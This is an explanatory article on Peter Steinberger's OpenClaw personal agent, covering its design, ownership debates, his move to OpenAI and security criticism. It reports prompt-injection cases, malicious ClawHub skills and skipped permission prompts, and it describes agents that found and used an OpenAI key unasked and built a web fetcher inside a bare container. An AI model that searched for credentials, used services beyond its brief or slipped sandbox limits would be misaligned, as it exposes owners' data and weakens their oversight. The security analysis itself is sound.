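# Peter Steinberger on personal AI agents, user ownership and acceptable risk

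## Steinberger, OpenClaw and full access to a computer, 2025 to January 2026

Peter Steinberger is an Austrian programmer who created OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal AI agent. Such an agent uses a language model to act for one person through that person's files, accounts and devices. Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. By February 2026 it had more than 175,000 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview with him. Security researchers criticized the software in the same weeks, because an agent with so much access can do serious damage if it makes a mistake or an outsider gains control of it. People have since argued over who should own such an agent, how much of a person's life it should have access to and who is responsible for the harm it does.

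Before he turned to AI, Steinberger spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, a company whose software displays PDF documents inside other companies' apps. It began as a favor to a friend who needed to show a PDF on an iPad, when Steinberger thought the existing tools were poor. He sold the company, stopped enjoying programming and stayed away from it for about three years. He came back in 2025, just as coding agents were becoming useful. In these programs, a language model writes, runs and corrects code on the user's own machine.

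The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced OpenClaw's names through the project's version history. The project began as Warelay on 24 November 2025 and became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot (at first in capitals) on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January.

### How OpenClaw handles a message

OpenClaw connects a separate language model, chosen by the owner, to chat apps and to the tools on a computer. It does this through the gateway, a process that runs all the time on the owner's laptop, home server or rented server.

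Suppose the owner asks the agent on WhatsApp to find a plumber's invoice and email it to an accountant. The message first reaches the gateway, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and the other chat apps. According to FreeAcademy's online lesson *Understanding the Gateway*, the gateway puts the message into a standard format, adds context and sends everything to the model. The context consists of notes from memory, the owner's settings and any relevant skills, which are add-ons, written largely as text instructions, that tell the agent how to do a task. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

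The model can answer with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request to run a command, read a file or open a web page. The gateway carries out the tool call and returns the result to the model, which may then make another. For the invoice, one call might search the disk, the next open the most likely file and a third send the email. When the model answers without another tool call, the gateway posts the answer in the WhatsApp chat. Phones and other computers can also connect, and OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* lists the camera, screen recording and location among the functions they can offer.

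OpenClaw stores its memory as plain text files in a folder on the machine where the gateway runs. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, one file holds lasting facts and preferences and loads at the start of each session, while dated files hold each day's notes. The owner can read, correct or delete them in any text editor. This makes OpenClaw local-first, meaning that the agent runs and stores its data on hardware the user controls, even if the language model runs elsewhere. But much of this data still leaves the machine. The gateway sends whatever it loads from memory to the model's provider, unless the owner runs a model at home, and the search function for older notes uses an OpenAI service by default.

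The model receives its owner's requests and the contents of a stranger's email in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, which is the weak point of the design. Prompt injection exploits this with text planted in a message, web page or file that a model obeys as if its user had written it. In an October 2025 talk, Willison, who coined the term, showed a web page with instructions presented as a request for help with "debugging". They told any agent reading the page to search the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep access keys, and encode what it found. He attributes the danger to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that reads its owner's email and browses the web has all three. Steinberger acknowledged the problem when he announced the name OpenClaw, calling prompt injection "an industry-wide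 unsolved problem" and advising people to use strong models.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A model inside one may still obey a planted instruction, but any damage is limited to what the sandbox lets it reach.

### "Claude Code Is My Computer"

Steinberger had decided to give an AI agent full access to his computer well before OpenClaw existed. In June 2025 he published a blog post, "Claude Code Is My Computer", about the coding agent that Anthropic had released that February. Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs a command, but for two months Steinberger had been starting it with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns those questions off. Programmers call this YOLO mode, and he later compared OpenClaw itself to it. He used the flag on an ordinary Mac, although Anthropic's documentation,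 as he quoted it, reserved it for Docker containers (a common form of sandbox) without internet access.

In the post, Steinberger acknowledged that "a rogue prompt could theoretically nuke my system," a passage that appears in the blog roundup *Claude Code Experience* (2025). He made hourly backups, kept a separate clone of the disk, and reported "zero incidents" so far. In return, he had what he called a universal computer interface. He had pointed Claude at a backup disk and told it to restore a new Mac, including configuration files, system preferences and command-line tools. He also let it commit code, open pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and repair failed builds.

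Readers argued about the post on the forum Hacker News. One commenter described watching Claude, also in permission-skipping mode, write and run a script that deleted the commenter's home folder. Others doubted the story. The commenter had backups and was not bothered, which is roughly how Steinberger's safeguards are meant to work. In the same thread, Willison worried less about deleted data than about leaks, which backups cannot reverse. Hidden instructions on a website or in an email could lead Claude Code to steal account credentials and send them to an attacker. He thought such attacks on particular individuals were unlikely at the time, but he still would not run the agent in that mode himself.

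Willison's case also makes the two months without incidents somewhat weaker evidence of safety, because an owner would notice a wiped disk at once but may see no sign of a stolen key until someone uses it, and perhaps not even then.

Another commenter doubted that Steinberger was watching closely enough to know whether anything had gone wrong, and pointed out that rolling back helps only with problems he catches in time. The question was fair, and a later post on his blog, steipete, is subtitled "Why I stopped reading code and started watching it stream by." His answer in the thread began "No risk, no fun." He added that he didn't run a critical website, that everything he built was open source and anyone could verify it, and that he was his own boss.

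Steinberger considered the risk acceptable because it was his own. This is reasonable for a ruined laptop, which he had prepared for, but it covers less than he seemed to assume because a personal computer also holds other people's information. In an early experiment in 2025, he loaded his WhatsApp data into GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and asked it what made a friendship meaningful. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the answers brought friends to tears. Those friends had written much of the material, but he did not mention asking them before using it.

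The software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) was one of the people most uneasy about letting agents skip permission prompts, but in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* she conceded that she usually pressed approve when an agent asked to run a specific command. If most users do the same, the prompts protect them less than they appear to, and Steinberger gave up less protection by switching them off. Alpert's main complaint was that desktop operating systems are not really designed to put strong security boundaries between the different things running on them. Little prevents an agent with its user's full permissions from getting at the data of every other program.

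### The voice message in Marrakesh

In November 2025 Steinberger was in his kitchen and wanted to check whether his computer had finished a coding job. In about an hour he wrote a small program that passed WhatsApp messages to Claude Code and sent the replies back, and in a few more hours he added support for images. He had tried to build something similar earlier in the year but stopped because he assumed the AI companies would do it, and they had not. He then took the program on a birthday trip to Marrakesh, where the internet connection was poor but WhatsApp worked, and used it to translate signs and find restaurants.

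Once, while walking around the city, Steinberger sent the agent a voice message asking about a restaurant. He had never built support for audio, but a typing indicator appeared, and the agent answered about ten seconds later. He asked it how it had managed this, and he has retold its explanation in at least two interviews.

The message had arrived as a file with no extension. The agent read the header, the opening bytes that identify a file's format, and found Opus audio. It converted the recording with the media tool ffmpeg, but Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, was not installed to transcribe it. In *OpenClaw Interview (English transcript, verbatim)*, Steinberger added that the agent had decided against installing Whisper because the download would have taken several minutes. It searched the computer and found an OpenAI key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service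 on its owner's account. It used the key and the data-transfer tool curl to send the recording to OpenAI, got the text back and answered the question. These details come from the agent's own description of its work, as Steinberger remembered it, but his two accounts agree on the sequence.

Steinberger said this was when he got hooked. He took it as evidence that a model trained to be good at coding becomes good at solving problems in general. The example does support him on usefulness, since nobody had planned the feature and an assistant confined to planned features would have returned an error message. He gave the same reason for OpenClaw's success over assistants that run in the cloud, arguing that an agent on your own computer can do anything you can do with the machine.

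By his account, Steinberger also had not told the agent to look for credentials, charge a transcription to his OpenAI account or send a recording of his voice to another company. He would surely have agreed, and the recording was only about a restaurant. But searching a computer for a key and then sending data over the internet are also the main steps of the theft that Willison had described in June. The difference is who requested those steps and where the data went. A model vulnerable to prompt injection can mistake an attacker's instructions for its user's and apply the same resourcefulness to carrying them out.

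The key was accessible for the reason Alpert had given two months earlier. It evidently lacked the protection that one of Steinberger's defenders had described in the June thread. The defender had argued that little could go wrong on a Mac with good backups, since macOS keeps passwords in a store that opens only with a fingerprint.

In the same interview, Steinberger described a friend who installed OpenClaw and asked it to look through his computer and write a narrative of his past year. The result was surprisingly good, because the agent had found audio recordings that the friend used to make every Sunday and had since forgotten. The story is delightful, as Steinberger intended, but it also suggests that people who give an agent access to their whole computer may not know what is on it. He knew that the agent's memory files could be sensitive and said that his own contained things he did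 not want leaked.

### The public Discord bot

Steinberger had trouble explaining on Twitter why this was exciting, and concluded that people had to experience it. When a contributor known as Shadow offered code to connect the agent to Discord, a group-chat service, he hesitated because the project was still a WhatsApp relay. He accepted the code because a Discord server would let him show the agent to strangers without giving them his phone number. By his account, he put his own bot on a public server around 1 January 2026.

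On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the precautions as "No security." He had not built sandboxing yet, so he "just prompted it to, like, only listen to me." Visitors watched him use the agent to develop its own software, and some tried to hack it. In the *OpenClaw Interview*, he agreed when the interviewer suggested that he had locked the bot to his user ID, but then described written instructions. These warned the model that other people were dangerous and told it to respond to everyone but listen only to its owner. To respond to everyone, the bot had to read what everyone wrote, so strangers' text reached the model regardless of any ID check.

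The protection therefore depended on the model giving more weight to Steinberger's text than to an attacker's, and prompt injection attacks that preference. As far as he knew, the protection held up. He said the agent laughed at the people who tried to trick it, and nobody had extracted the one file he kept secret, which describes the agent's personality and values. This is some evidence that a good model with clear instructions can resist casual attempts, but little evidence that it can resist a patient attacker. A successful attack could also have done more than expose that file, because the agent's tools ran without a sandbox.

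The project's security page of 3 December 2025, *Security* (2025), described giving an AI agent the power to run any command on your machine as "spicy" and recounted an incident from the first day. A friendly tester had asked the agent to list everything in the home directory and share the output, and the agent posted the whole directory structure to a group chat. A request that looked harmless was enough to cause this. Steinberger went ahead with the Discord bot about four weeks after the page appeared.

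OpenClaw soon added an option to run the agent's tools inside Docker containers, described in *Sandboxing* (2026), dated 9 January. By default, these containers have no network connection and use a separate folder instead of the owner's files. The page calls this "not a perfect security boundary", since the gateway itself stays outside the containers and the owner can allow particular tools to run outside too. The defaults also limit the kind of improvisation that had won Steinberger over. Under them, the agent could not have produced the Marrakesh answer as it did, because it would have had no route to OpenAI and probably no key.

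One setting runs group chats in a sandbox but leaves the owner's main chat with full access to the machine. This would have confined the strangers on Discord to the sandbox. It offers no protection when the owner asks the agent in the main chat to read a web page containing planted instructions, because the tools there still run outside the sandbox.

Users had to decide for themselves how much of this to adopt. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), from 6 January, called the software "both a product and an experiment", said no setup was perfectly secure and asked owners to be deliberate about who could talk to the bot, where it could act and what it could touch. The documentation for OpenClaw's June 2026 release listed sandboxing as off by default.

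## User ownership and the move to OpenAI, January to October 2026

Steinberger ran his agent on his own computer because it could do more there. He also argued that people should own their agents. OpenClaw turned this into a slogan in the summer of 2026, in a post he co-signed: "Your agent, your machine, your rules."

### The case against cloud assistants

Many AI assistants run on a company's servers and reach a person's email or calendar through connectors, which are official links between two services. In an April 2026 talk, Steinberger objected that connectors such as the one for Gmail give the company broad access to its users' information. According to *State of the Claw*, AI Engineer's summary of the talk, he preferred that the user keep the data and the agent send a limited amount to a more capable model when a task requires it.

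OpenClaw's memory files suit this arrangement. They are ordinary text, so they work with any model. An owner who tires of one company's prices or rules can switch to another company's model without losing the information in those files, such as who her dentist is. Steinberger wanted the project as a whole to be just as free to use different models, with support for many of them, including local ones.

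He also argued that an agent should use the access its owner already has. A start-up may struggle to get an official connector, but an agent on the user's computer can open the websites and apps the user is logged in to. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled watching his agent "happily click the 'I'm not a robot' button."

Websites use that button to keep programs out, which is a problem for the argument. A person who is allowed to use a website may still break its rules by sending a program in her place. AI Engineer notes that the talk did not establish that such access complies with every service's rules. Connectors can also be safer, because a user can often limit one to reading mail and withdraw the permission later, whereas an agent in a logged-in browser can do nearly anything the user can.

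### What an OpenClaw user owns

Ownership can refer to the data, the hardware, the model or the code, and OpenClaw gives its users a different amount of control over each.

Users have the most control over the memory files, at least while these are on their own hardware, which is optional. In late January 2026, people were buying Mac minis, small Apple desktop computers, to run the agent. Cloudflare, which rents out computing on its network, offered them a way to run it on Cloudflare's servers instead (Cloudflare, 2026). Users who do this don't need to buy a computer, but they give up the agent's main selling point, which was that it ran on their own machines.

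Users choose the model, but most do not own it. With Claude or GPT, they pay for access, and the provider can raise the price or retire the model. Using an open-weight model is closer to ownership, because anyone can download the files and keep them.

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the code. Ordinarily this helps only programmers, but Steinberger gave the agent knowledge of its own source code and documentation, so an owner who dislikes something can ask the agent to rewrite it. Many people who had never written software then sent their changes to the project. He called these contributions "prompt requests" and admitted that the quality was often poor, but he considered each person's first "a win for our society." The licence does not give contributors a vote on what the project does next.

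### What leaves the machine

The claim that users keep their data is harder to assess when the model runs on a provider's servers. Suppose an owner asks through Telegram whether she can have dinner with a friend on Thursday. The gateway on her computer sends the provider her question, the recent conversation and the file of lasting facts about her. The model requests her calendar, and the gateway sends back Thursday's entries, one of which may be a medical appointment. If the model then requests the friend's latest emails to find out which restaurant they had in mind, the friend's words go to the provider as well.

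Unlike a company with standing access to a mailbox, the provider never receives the whole archive. But the "limited" amount Steinberger describes has no fixed cap. Unless the owner has restricted the tools, the remote model's output determines which files the agent sends, and over several months these may include much of what she has. The agent can also send data to companies the owner did not choose for the task, as Steinberger's did with his voice message in Marrakesh.

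Switching models does not undo any of this. The old provider may still have what it received, depending on its retention rules, and the new one gets the file of lasting facts in the first session. The freedom to switch therefore protects an owner well against rising prices or a discontinued model, but less well against disclosure.

An owner can stop the flow of data to a model provider by running the model at home as well as the agent. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw and NVIDIA's open Nemotron models with a single command, so the whole agent can run privately on the owner's hardware. Steinberger wants OpenClaw to support local models, but he warns against the fairly small ones that people are most likely to run because they fit on an ordinary laptop. In the April talk he said that small models without serious training against manipulation were a particular concern once they could browse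 the web or read email. OpenClaw warns users who choose such a setup.

His concern was prompt injection. He said strong models had become better at handling a web page or an email safely when the software labels it as untrusted, although an attacker who can keep writing to an agent may still get through. A weak model is more likely to obey instructions in the page or email, and could then send the owner's files to a stranger even if it had never sent any data to OpenAI or Anthropic.

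A small local model may be the better choice for an agent that only sorts documents and has no internet access. For one that reads email, Steinberger is probably right that a strong remote model is safer, but the owner gives up some of the privacy that local-first software is supposed to offer. Sending only selected data to the strong model does not fully solve the problem, because something has to select the data. If a small local model does this, an attacker can try to deceive that model first.

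The warning is about weak models, wherever they run. It would mostly not apply to a strong open model on an expensive home computer, but few people own such a computer.

### Joining OpenAI

By late January 2026 the project was wearing Steinberger out. Anthropic had asked him to drop the name Clawdbot, which sounded like Claude. While he was renaming his accounts, strangers took over the old names within seconds and used them to spread malware. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he came close to deleting the project but kept it because contributors had put time into it and had plans for it. Before he settled on the name OpenClaw, he phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether the name was acceptable. Fortune (2026) reported that he was also losing up to $10,000 a month on the server.

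On 15 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Altman wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents," Mathew reported in *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also approached Steinberger. According to Fortune, he chose OpenAI to get the "latest toys" he needed to expand his idea.

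In his own post, Steinberger wrote that his next mission was "to build an agent that even my mum can use." He said this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" and access to the newest models and research. He could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already built one and did not want to build another. He thought joining OpenAI was the fastest way to bring agents to everyone.

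The ownership argument is hard to apply to Steinberger's mother. For a long time, users could install OpenClaw only by downloading its source code and building it with typed commands. Someone who cannot do that is unlikely to back up the memory files, choose a model that resists manipulation or decide which folders the agent should never see. In his introduction to their interview, Fridman had told listeners that control over their data also made them responsible for protecting it. An agent for Steinberger's mother would have to shift much of that responsibility to someone else, most obviously the company that supplies it. Steinberger did not discuss in the post whether her agent would run on her own machine.

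Steinberger promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent." He described it as a place for people "that want a way to own their data," and wanted it to support more models and companies.

### The foundation and its money

The move was controversial because OpenClaw had become, in Fortune's words, "something of a philosophical challenge to an AI status quo," and its creator was joining one of the largest AI companies. Some suspected that OpenAI had in effect bought the project. Steinberger replied on X that OpenAI had hired him, not OpenClaw, and that the foundation would have sponsors but no owners.

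The foundation was still not quite running at the time of the April talk. Notes on the talk, titled *OpenClaw Foundation*, attribute the delay to the US banking system, which Steinberger found "slow and very confused when you're not American." The notes list NVIDIA, Microsoft, Tencent and ByteDance among the corporate contributors, besides OpenAI. He had spread the maintainers, who review and accept changes to the code, across several companies so that no single one would appear to control it.

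By the summer, OpenClaw had announced that the foundation was a 501(c)(3) organization, the main category of tax-exempt charity in the United States. Such a charity has no shareholders, so OpenAI cannot take it over by buying shares. The foundation had hired ten full-time employees, six of them engineers. The University of Michigan was its largest donor, and OpenAI, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company were also major donors. The announcement did not include the amounts donated, so it is hard to judge how well the foundation would manage if OpenAI stopped giving.

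These arrangements address the charge that OpenAI owns OpenClaw, but they do less to address its influence over the project. According to the same announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones," and he also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements OpenAI and OpenClaw share. He therefore makes technical decisions for a project that is meant to be neutral between his employer and other companies. OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open, and the announcement gives no sign that it has interfered. A conflict of interest could still affect small matters, such as which provider's model the software suggests first or which company's integration is repaired sooner.

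If users lost confidence in Steinberger, the licence would let them copy the code and continue without him, and maintainers at Red Hat or Tencent would have the skills to do it. But they would need to replace both his judgment and the AI agents he ran with OpenAI's funding. In May 2026 he posted a bill of $1,305,088.81 for 30 days of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI covered. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* attributed the bill to about 100 coding agents that a team of three was using to work on OpenClaw. The agents reviewed proposed changes, looked for security holes and wrote fixes, according to The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI*.

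The May bill was about 130 times the highest monthly loss he had reported before he joined. In October he said that he had spent $10 million the previous month on tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Cawley (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, remarked that OpenAI could afford it. That figure covered all his AI work, so it is weaker evidence about OpenClaw than the May bill, and Steinberger conceded that "not all of that is useful." A successor could surely maintain the software for less. But OpenClaw had been receiving a level of automated maintenance that an open licence does not provide and that its donors might not want to pay for.

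### Dots and the October question about the cloud

OpenAI introduced its own personal agents, called Dots, in late September 2026. ClawBeat's *Vibe Check* (2026) reported that they run on cloud computers and can filter email or warn of meeting conflicts without being asked. Each Dot is a continuing chat with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026) contrasted Dots, which rely heavily on connections to services such as email, calendars and Slack, with OpenClaw, which relies on text files for memory and personality.

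Dots are thus close to the kind of assistant Steinberger had criticized in April. They are also much easier for his mother to use than software she has to install and maintain. ClawBeat's accounts of the launch do not connect him with Dots, although Altman had hired him to work on personal agents. Reports of his next public conversation, in October, do not mention any comment from him on Dots either.

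That conversation was with Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, at the company's conference in San Francisco. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator spent $10 million on AI tokens last month* (2026), a summary of InfoWorld's report, quotes Steinberger as asking, "Why is this still using my computer? Shouldn't this all be in the cloud?" The questions sound like a reversal, since he had helped to popularize running an agent at home.

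The remark was probably about software development. *OpenClaw小龙虾之父谈AI智能体* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, places it in a discussion of infrastructure for AI agents, which Steinberger thought had not kept up with the technology. The article reports that he asked why some workloads still needed his own computer, but he did not mention personal agents there. His team was already running its coding agents in the cloud in May, so wanting to move the remaining work there would not be new. Code for a public project also contains few of the private details that made him want to keep an agent's memory at home.

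Later in the conversation, Knecht asked whether people would soon run hundreds of agents each. Steinberger doubted it and said everyone might instead have one assistant that works all day and anticipates its user's needs. 金融界 did not report him saying whose computer the assistant would run on.

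## Answers to the security critics, January and February 2026

In the last week of January 2026, as installations of OpenClaw grew rapidly, security researchers began examining it. Some scanned the internet for agents that strangers could reach, and others checked the skills users were downloading. Steinberger answered them most fully in his February interview with Lex Fridman, where he was both irritated by their reports and grateful for them.

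### Control panels on the open internet

OpenClaw's gateway has a control panel, a web page where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. The internet-scanning company Censys looked for panels that outsiders could reach by searching for public pages with the panel's title. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the count rose in less than a week from about 1,000 to 21,639 on 31 January. Most of the pages required a token, which works like a password, so a stranger could not get in just by finding one.

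SecurityScorecard, another security company, soon counted almost twice as many instances as Censys. According to Techzine, its search by page title found 24,034, close to the Censys count, and the total reached 40,214 once it searched by the panel's icon. Some of the difference therefore comes from the method, though the number was also rising during the count. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes 35.4% of the instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on the machine. The attacker would also gain the agent's access to email, stored passwords and anything else the owner had connected.

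Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company linked 549 of the instances to earlier breaches. This does not establish that attackers got in through OpenClaw, because many instances ran on rented cloud servers and another customer may have had the same internet address before.

Steinberger blamed much of the exposure on users who ignored the documentation, but some of the flaws were in the software. Tenable, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, described one that let outsiders bypass the login when the gateway ran behind a common kind of reverse proxy (a server that passes on requests from the internet). Owners who had set up a proxy might well have thought they were being careful. Tenable also listed three vulnerabilities that could let an attacker run code or commands.

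### Malicious skills and prompt injection

Most users get their skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. A skill can include scripts as well as written instructions. VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, warned that without a sandbox, an attack could affect nearly the whole system.

In January Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, showed how easily a bad skill could spread. He published one called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people think like Elon Musk, and used a script to add 4,000 downloads to its count. ClawHub offered the download count as a sign that a skill was safe, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. People who ran O'Reilly's skill saw a harmless message saying they had been hacked. In other tests, he got into agents through their internet-facing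 parts and got ClawHub to run code hidden in an image file.

Criminals were using the marketplace too. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent. Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious, and SC Media added that 335 of these seemed to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, including fake security scanners, among more than 10,700. Their share had fallen from about 12% to 8%, but their number had more than doubled.

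Snyk checked 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 of them, about one in fifty, as malicious. It counted only harmful text instructions that a person had verified, which may explain why its figure is so much lower than Koi's. One in fifty is still a lot for add-ons that may run with full access to someone's computer.

Prompt injection does not require the owner to install anything. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) told programmers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model fully controls what the agent does next. With OpenClaw, that could be anyone whose email the agent reads. OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem." O'Reilly preferred to call the risks of agents manageable rather than solvable, because the access that makes an agent useful is also what an attacker wants.

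### Steinberger's replies

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steinberger said the security reports had annoyed him at first. Many were about control panels that people had put on the public internet, although he was "screaming in the docs, don't do that." But his software's settings allowed it, so the problems counted as serious vulnerabilities, and it took him a little while "to accept that that's how the game works."

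He went further in an interview with OpenAI, recorded just before he joined the company, according to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026). He explained that he had left the setting adjustable for people with unusual networks. In the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026), he said he had realized that he could not stop people from using OpenClaw in ways he did not intend, so he wanted to support those uses and keep people from hurting themselves. He was now treating predictable mistakes as something the software should handle, rather than leaving the consequences to whoever ignored a warning in the documentation.

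He still thought the critics exaggerated, some of them for attention. He told Fridman that OpenClaw was in many ways not much different from Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in permission-skipping mode, and that every engineer he knew who worked with agents used that mode. He said much of the risk would disappear if owners kept the agent on a private network and made sure nobody else talked to it. He told newcomers who asked him on Discord what a terminal was, "if you're asking me those questions, you shouldn't use it." He wanted them to wait until he had worked more things out, but they installed it anyway.

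Steinberger was still doing most of the work himself, and he wished more researchers would send fixes with their complaints. One did, and Steinberger "basically hired him." This was probably O'Reilly, who had contributed fixes and became the project's lead security advisor in early February. Before that appointment, O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger took the reports seriously, had "no ego about it" and began fixing things immediately. Steinberger later described being annoyed, but this does not seem to have slowed the repairs.

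The most concrete change was skill scanning, which OpenClaw announced on 7 February in a post Steinberger co-signed. When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub bundles its files and computes a fingerprint, which it checks against VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has not analyzed that bundle, a language model reads the whole skill and summarizes what it actually does. ClawHub then approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill becomes malicious.

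The post called this "not a silver bullet" and warned that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. The scan should work well against known malware but is less dependable against a skill that does harm through ordinary English, like the 76 Snyk confirmed, because the model has to judge text an attacker wrote to look innocent. Koi's count of 824 came nine days after the announcement, but it includes skills from before then, so it is weak evidence of how well the scanning worked.

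Steinberger also promised to focus on security next, and to make OpenClaw easier to install only once it was safe enough to recommend to his mother. This order was sensible, since the awkward installation presumably kept out some of the people least able to protect themselves. He told Fridman that slightly slower growth would help.

*OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, treated the interview as a confession that confirmed every concern researchers had raised about the project's governance. Its best example was the public Discord bot, which had relied on a written instruction to listen only to Steinberger. The post also said skills had "zero isolation" and no chain of verification, which was too strong. By then OpenClaw scanned the skills on ClawHub and offered a sandbox, although users still had to turn it on.

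### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January. Screenshots of agents apparently scheming against humans spread widely. People wrote to Steinberger in capital letters, begging him to shut the site down, although he had not built it. He told Fridman that Moltbook was art and "the finest slop", and that people had probably told their agents to write some of the most alarming posts.

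He was largely right about this. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found about 17,000 people controlling Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Willison (2026) also called most of the content "complete slop", though he took the site as evidence that agents had become much more powerful.

Steinberger was less convincing about security. He agreed that Moltbook was completely insecure, but asked what the worst outcome could be. He said someone might take over your agent's account and post slop for you, and "there's nothing private in there." Fridman objected that it could leak API keys, such as the one Steinberger's agent had used in Marrakesh. Steinberger said "Yeah, yeah" and turned to posts in which agents appeared to leak their owners' personal details. He said people had prompted these posts and the number in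 one was not real.

That argument deals with a hoax but not with Fridman's point. Even if Moltbook held nothing private, the agents reading it could have access to private files, and every post was text from a stranger. A researcher at Tenable tested this danger by asking agents on the site for information about their computers and trying to get them to run a command. Tenable (2026) reported "minimal success", although the researcher obtained some information. The result fits Steinberger's view that models resist simple tricks fairly well. It is also a reason to worry more than he did about stolen accounts, since a thief could use one to send such requests to other agents.

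### The argument from user responsibility

Steinberger's replies amount to an argument, though he never set it out formally. Someone who understands what the agent can do, runs it on a private network and lets nobody else talk to it takes a modest risk for a very useful tool. Programmers take a similar risk when they use permission-skipping mode. If adults may choose that risk for themselves, the critics have mostly documented what happens to people who ignore the advice on running the agent safely.

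Steinberger himself said that many users did not understand the risk. João Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 exposed instances between 27 January and 8 February and noted that even the creator did not consider the software safe for everyone. Steinberger had told friends who wanted it that they did not understand the risks yet. But he also installed it for a friend in Austria who was not very technical and, he said, "wouldn't really understand what I built." The friend was hooked within days. Steinberger told the story as early proof of the product's appeal, but it also suggests that he found it hard to follow his own advice about who should wait.

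Even an expert can give only partly informed consent, because the weak boundaries Alpert described make it hard to know exactly what an agent can reach. When people were shocked that Steinberger's agent had found and used his OpenAI key in Marrakesh, he replied that he had put the key in its environment for that purpose. His reply addresses the case of a key he remembered, but not something like the Sunday recordings that one of his friends had forgotten.

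The sources disagree about how much the recommended setup protected people. Censys found that OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default and that the documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote use, which supports Steinberger. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default, including the public internet. If so, many owners had exposed their agents without changing anything. The two companies may have looked at different versions or installation methods. Whichever company is right, Steinberger's eventual answer, that he should also support unintended uses, is the better one.

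Running the software correctly was also harder than the advice made it sound. Steinberger once shut down his Discord bot before bed but forgot about a background process that restarted it within seconds. When he woke about ten hours later, it had answered more than 800 messages. He read every message and found no harm, but most owners would not have known what to look for.

If only the owner talks to the agent, an attacker loses the most direct route to it, but planted instructions can still arrive in an email that the owner asks it to summarize. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published the month after Steinberger joined the company, reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use on people.

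Steinberger, who had already called prompt injection unsolved, replied that the latest models had much more training against it, so attackers had to work far harder than before. He said owners could also add a sandbox or a list of permitted contacts or actions. Fridman suggested that smarter models would be harder to fool but could do more damage when someone succeeded, and Steinberger agreed that this was "pretty much exactly" what would happen.

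A low failure rate may not be enough against a persistent attacker. Suppose a model resists 999 of every 1,000 hostile emails. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why Willison does not count AI filters as a security defence unless they work every time.

Willison's objection to permission-skipping mode is persuasive partly because he uses the mode himself. He raised it in San Francisco at Claude Code Anonymous, a name Steinberger also used for meetups he organized. Willison described three projects he had completed this way in 48 hours. In one, the agent got a new model running on unfamiliar hardware in 40 minutes, with three further prompts, while he had breakfast. He agreed with Steinberger about the benefits but concluded that people should run such agents in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer.

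Willison thought it was easy to restrict which files a sandboxed agent can reach, but much harder to restrict the network connections through which stolen data would leave. Steinberger ran into this difficulty when he later put his own agent in a container. The container was almost empty and had no program for fetching web pages, so he told the agent to be creative, and it built one with a C compiler. Its resourcefulness delighted him, but the episode also showed that removing the usual tools does not cut off an agent's network access.

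The comparison with coding agents is fair in terms of power, but OpenClaw is more exposed. A programmer can point a coding agent at a project that contains no secrets, as Willison often did, and stop it when the job is finished. A personal agent is most useful when it runs all day with access to its owner's messages, many of which come from other people. Every engineer Steinberger knew skipped permissions, which shows that they found it worthwhile, but their choice is little evidence of the risk to someone who has never used a terminal.

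### Harm to people who never agreed

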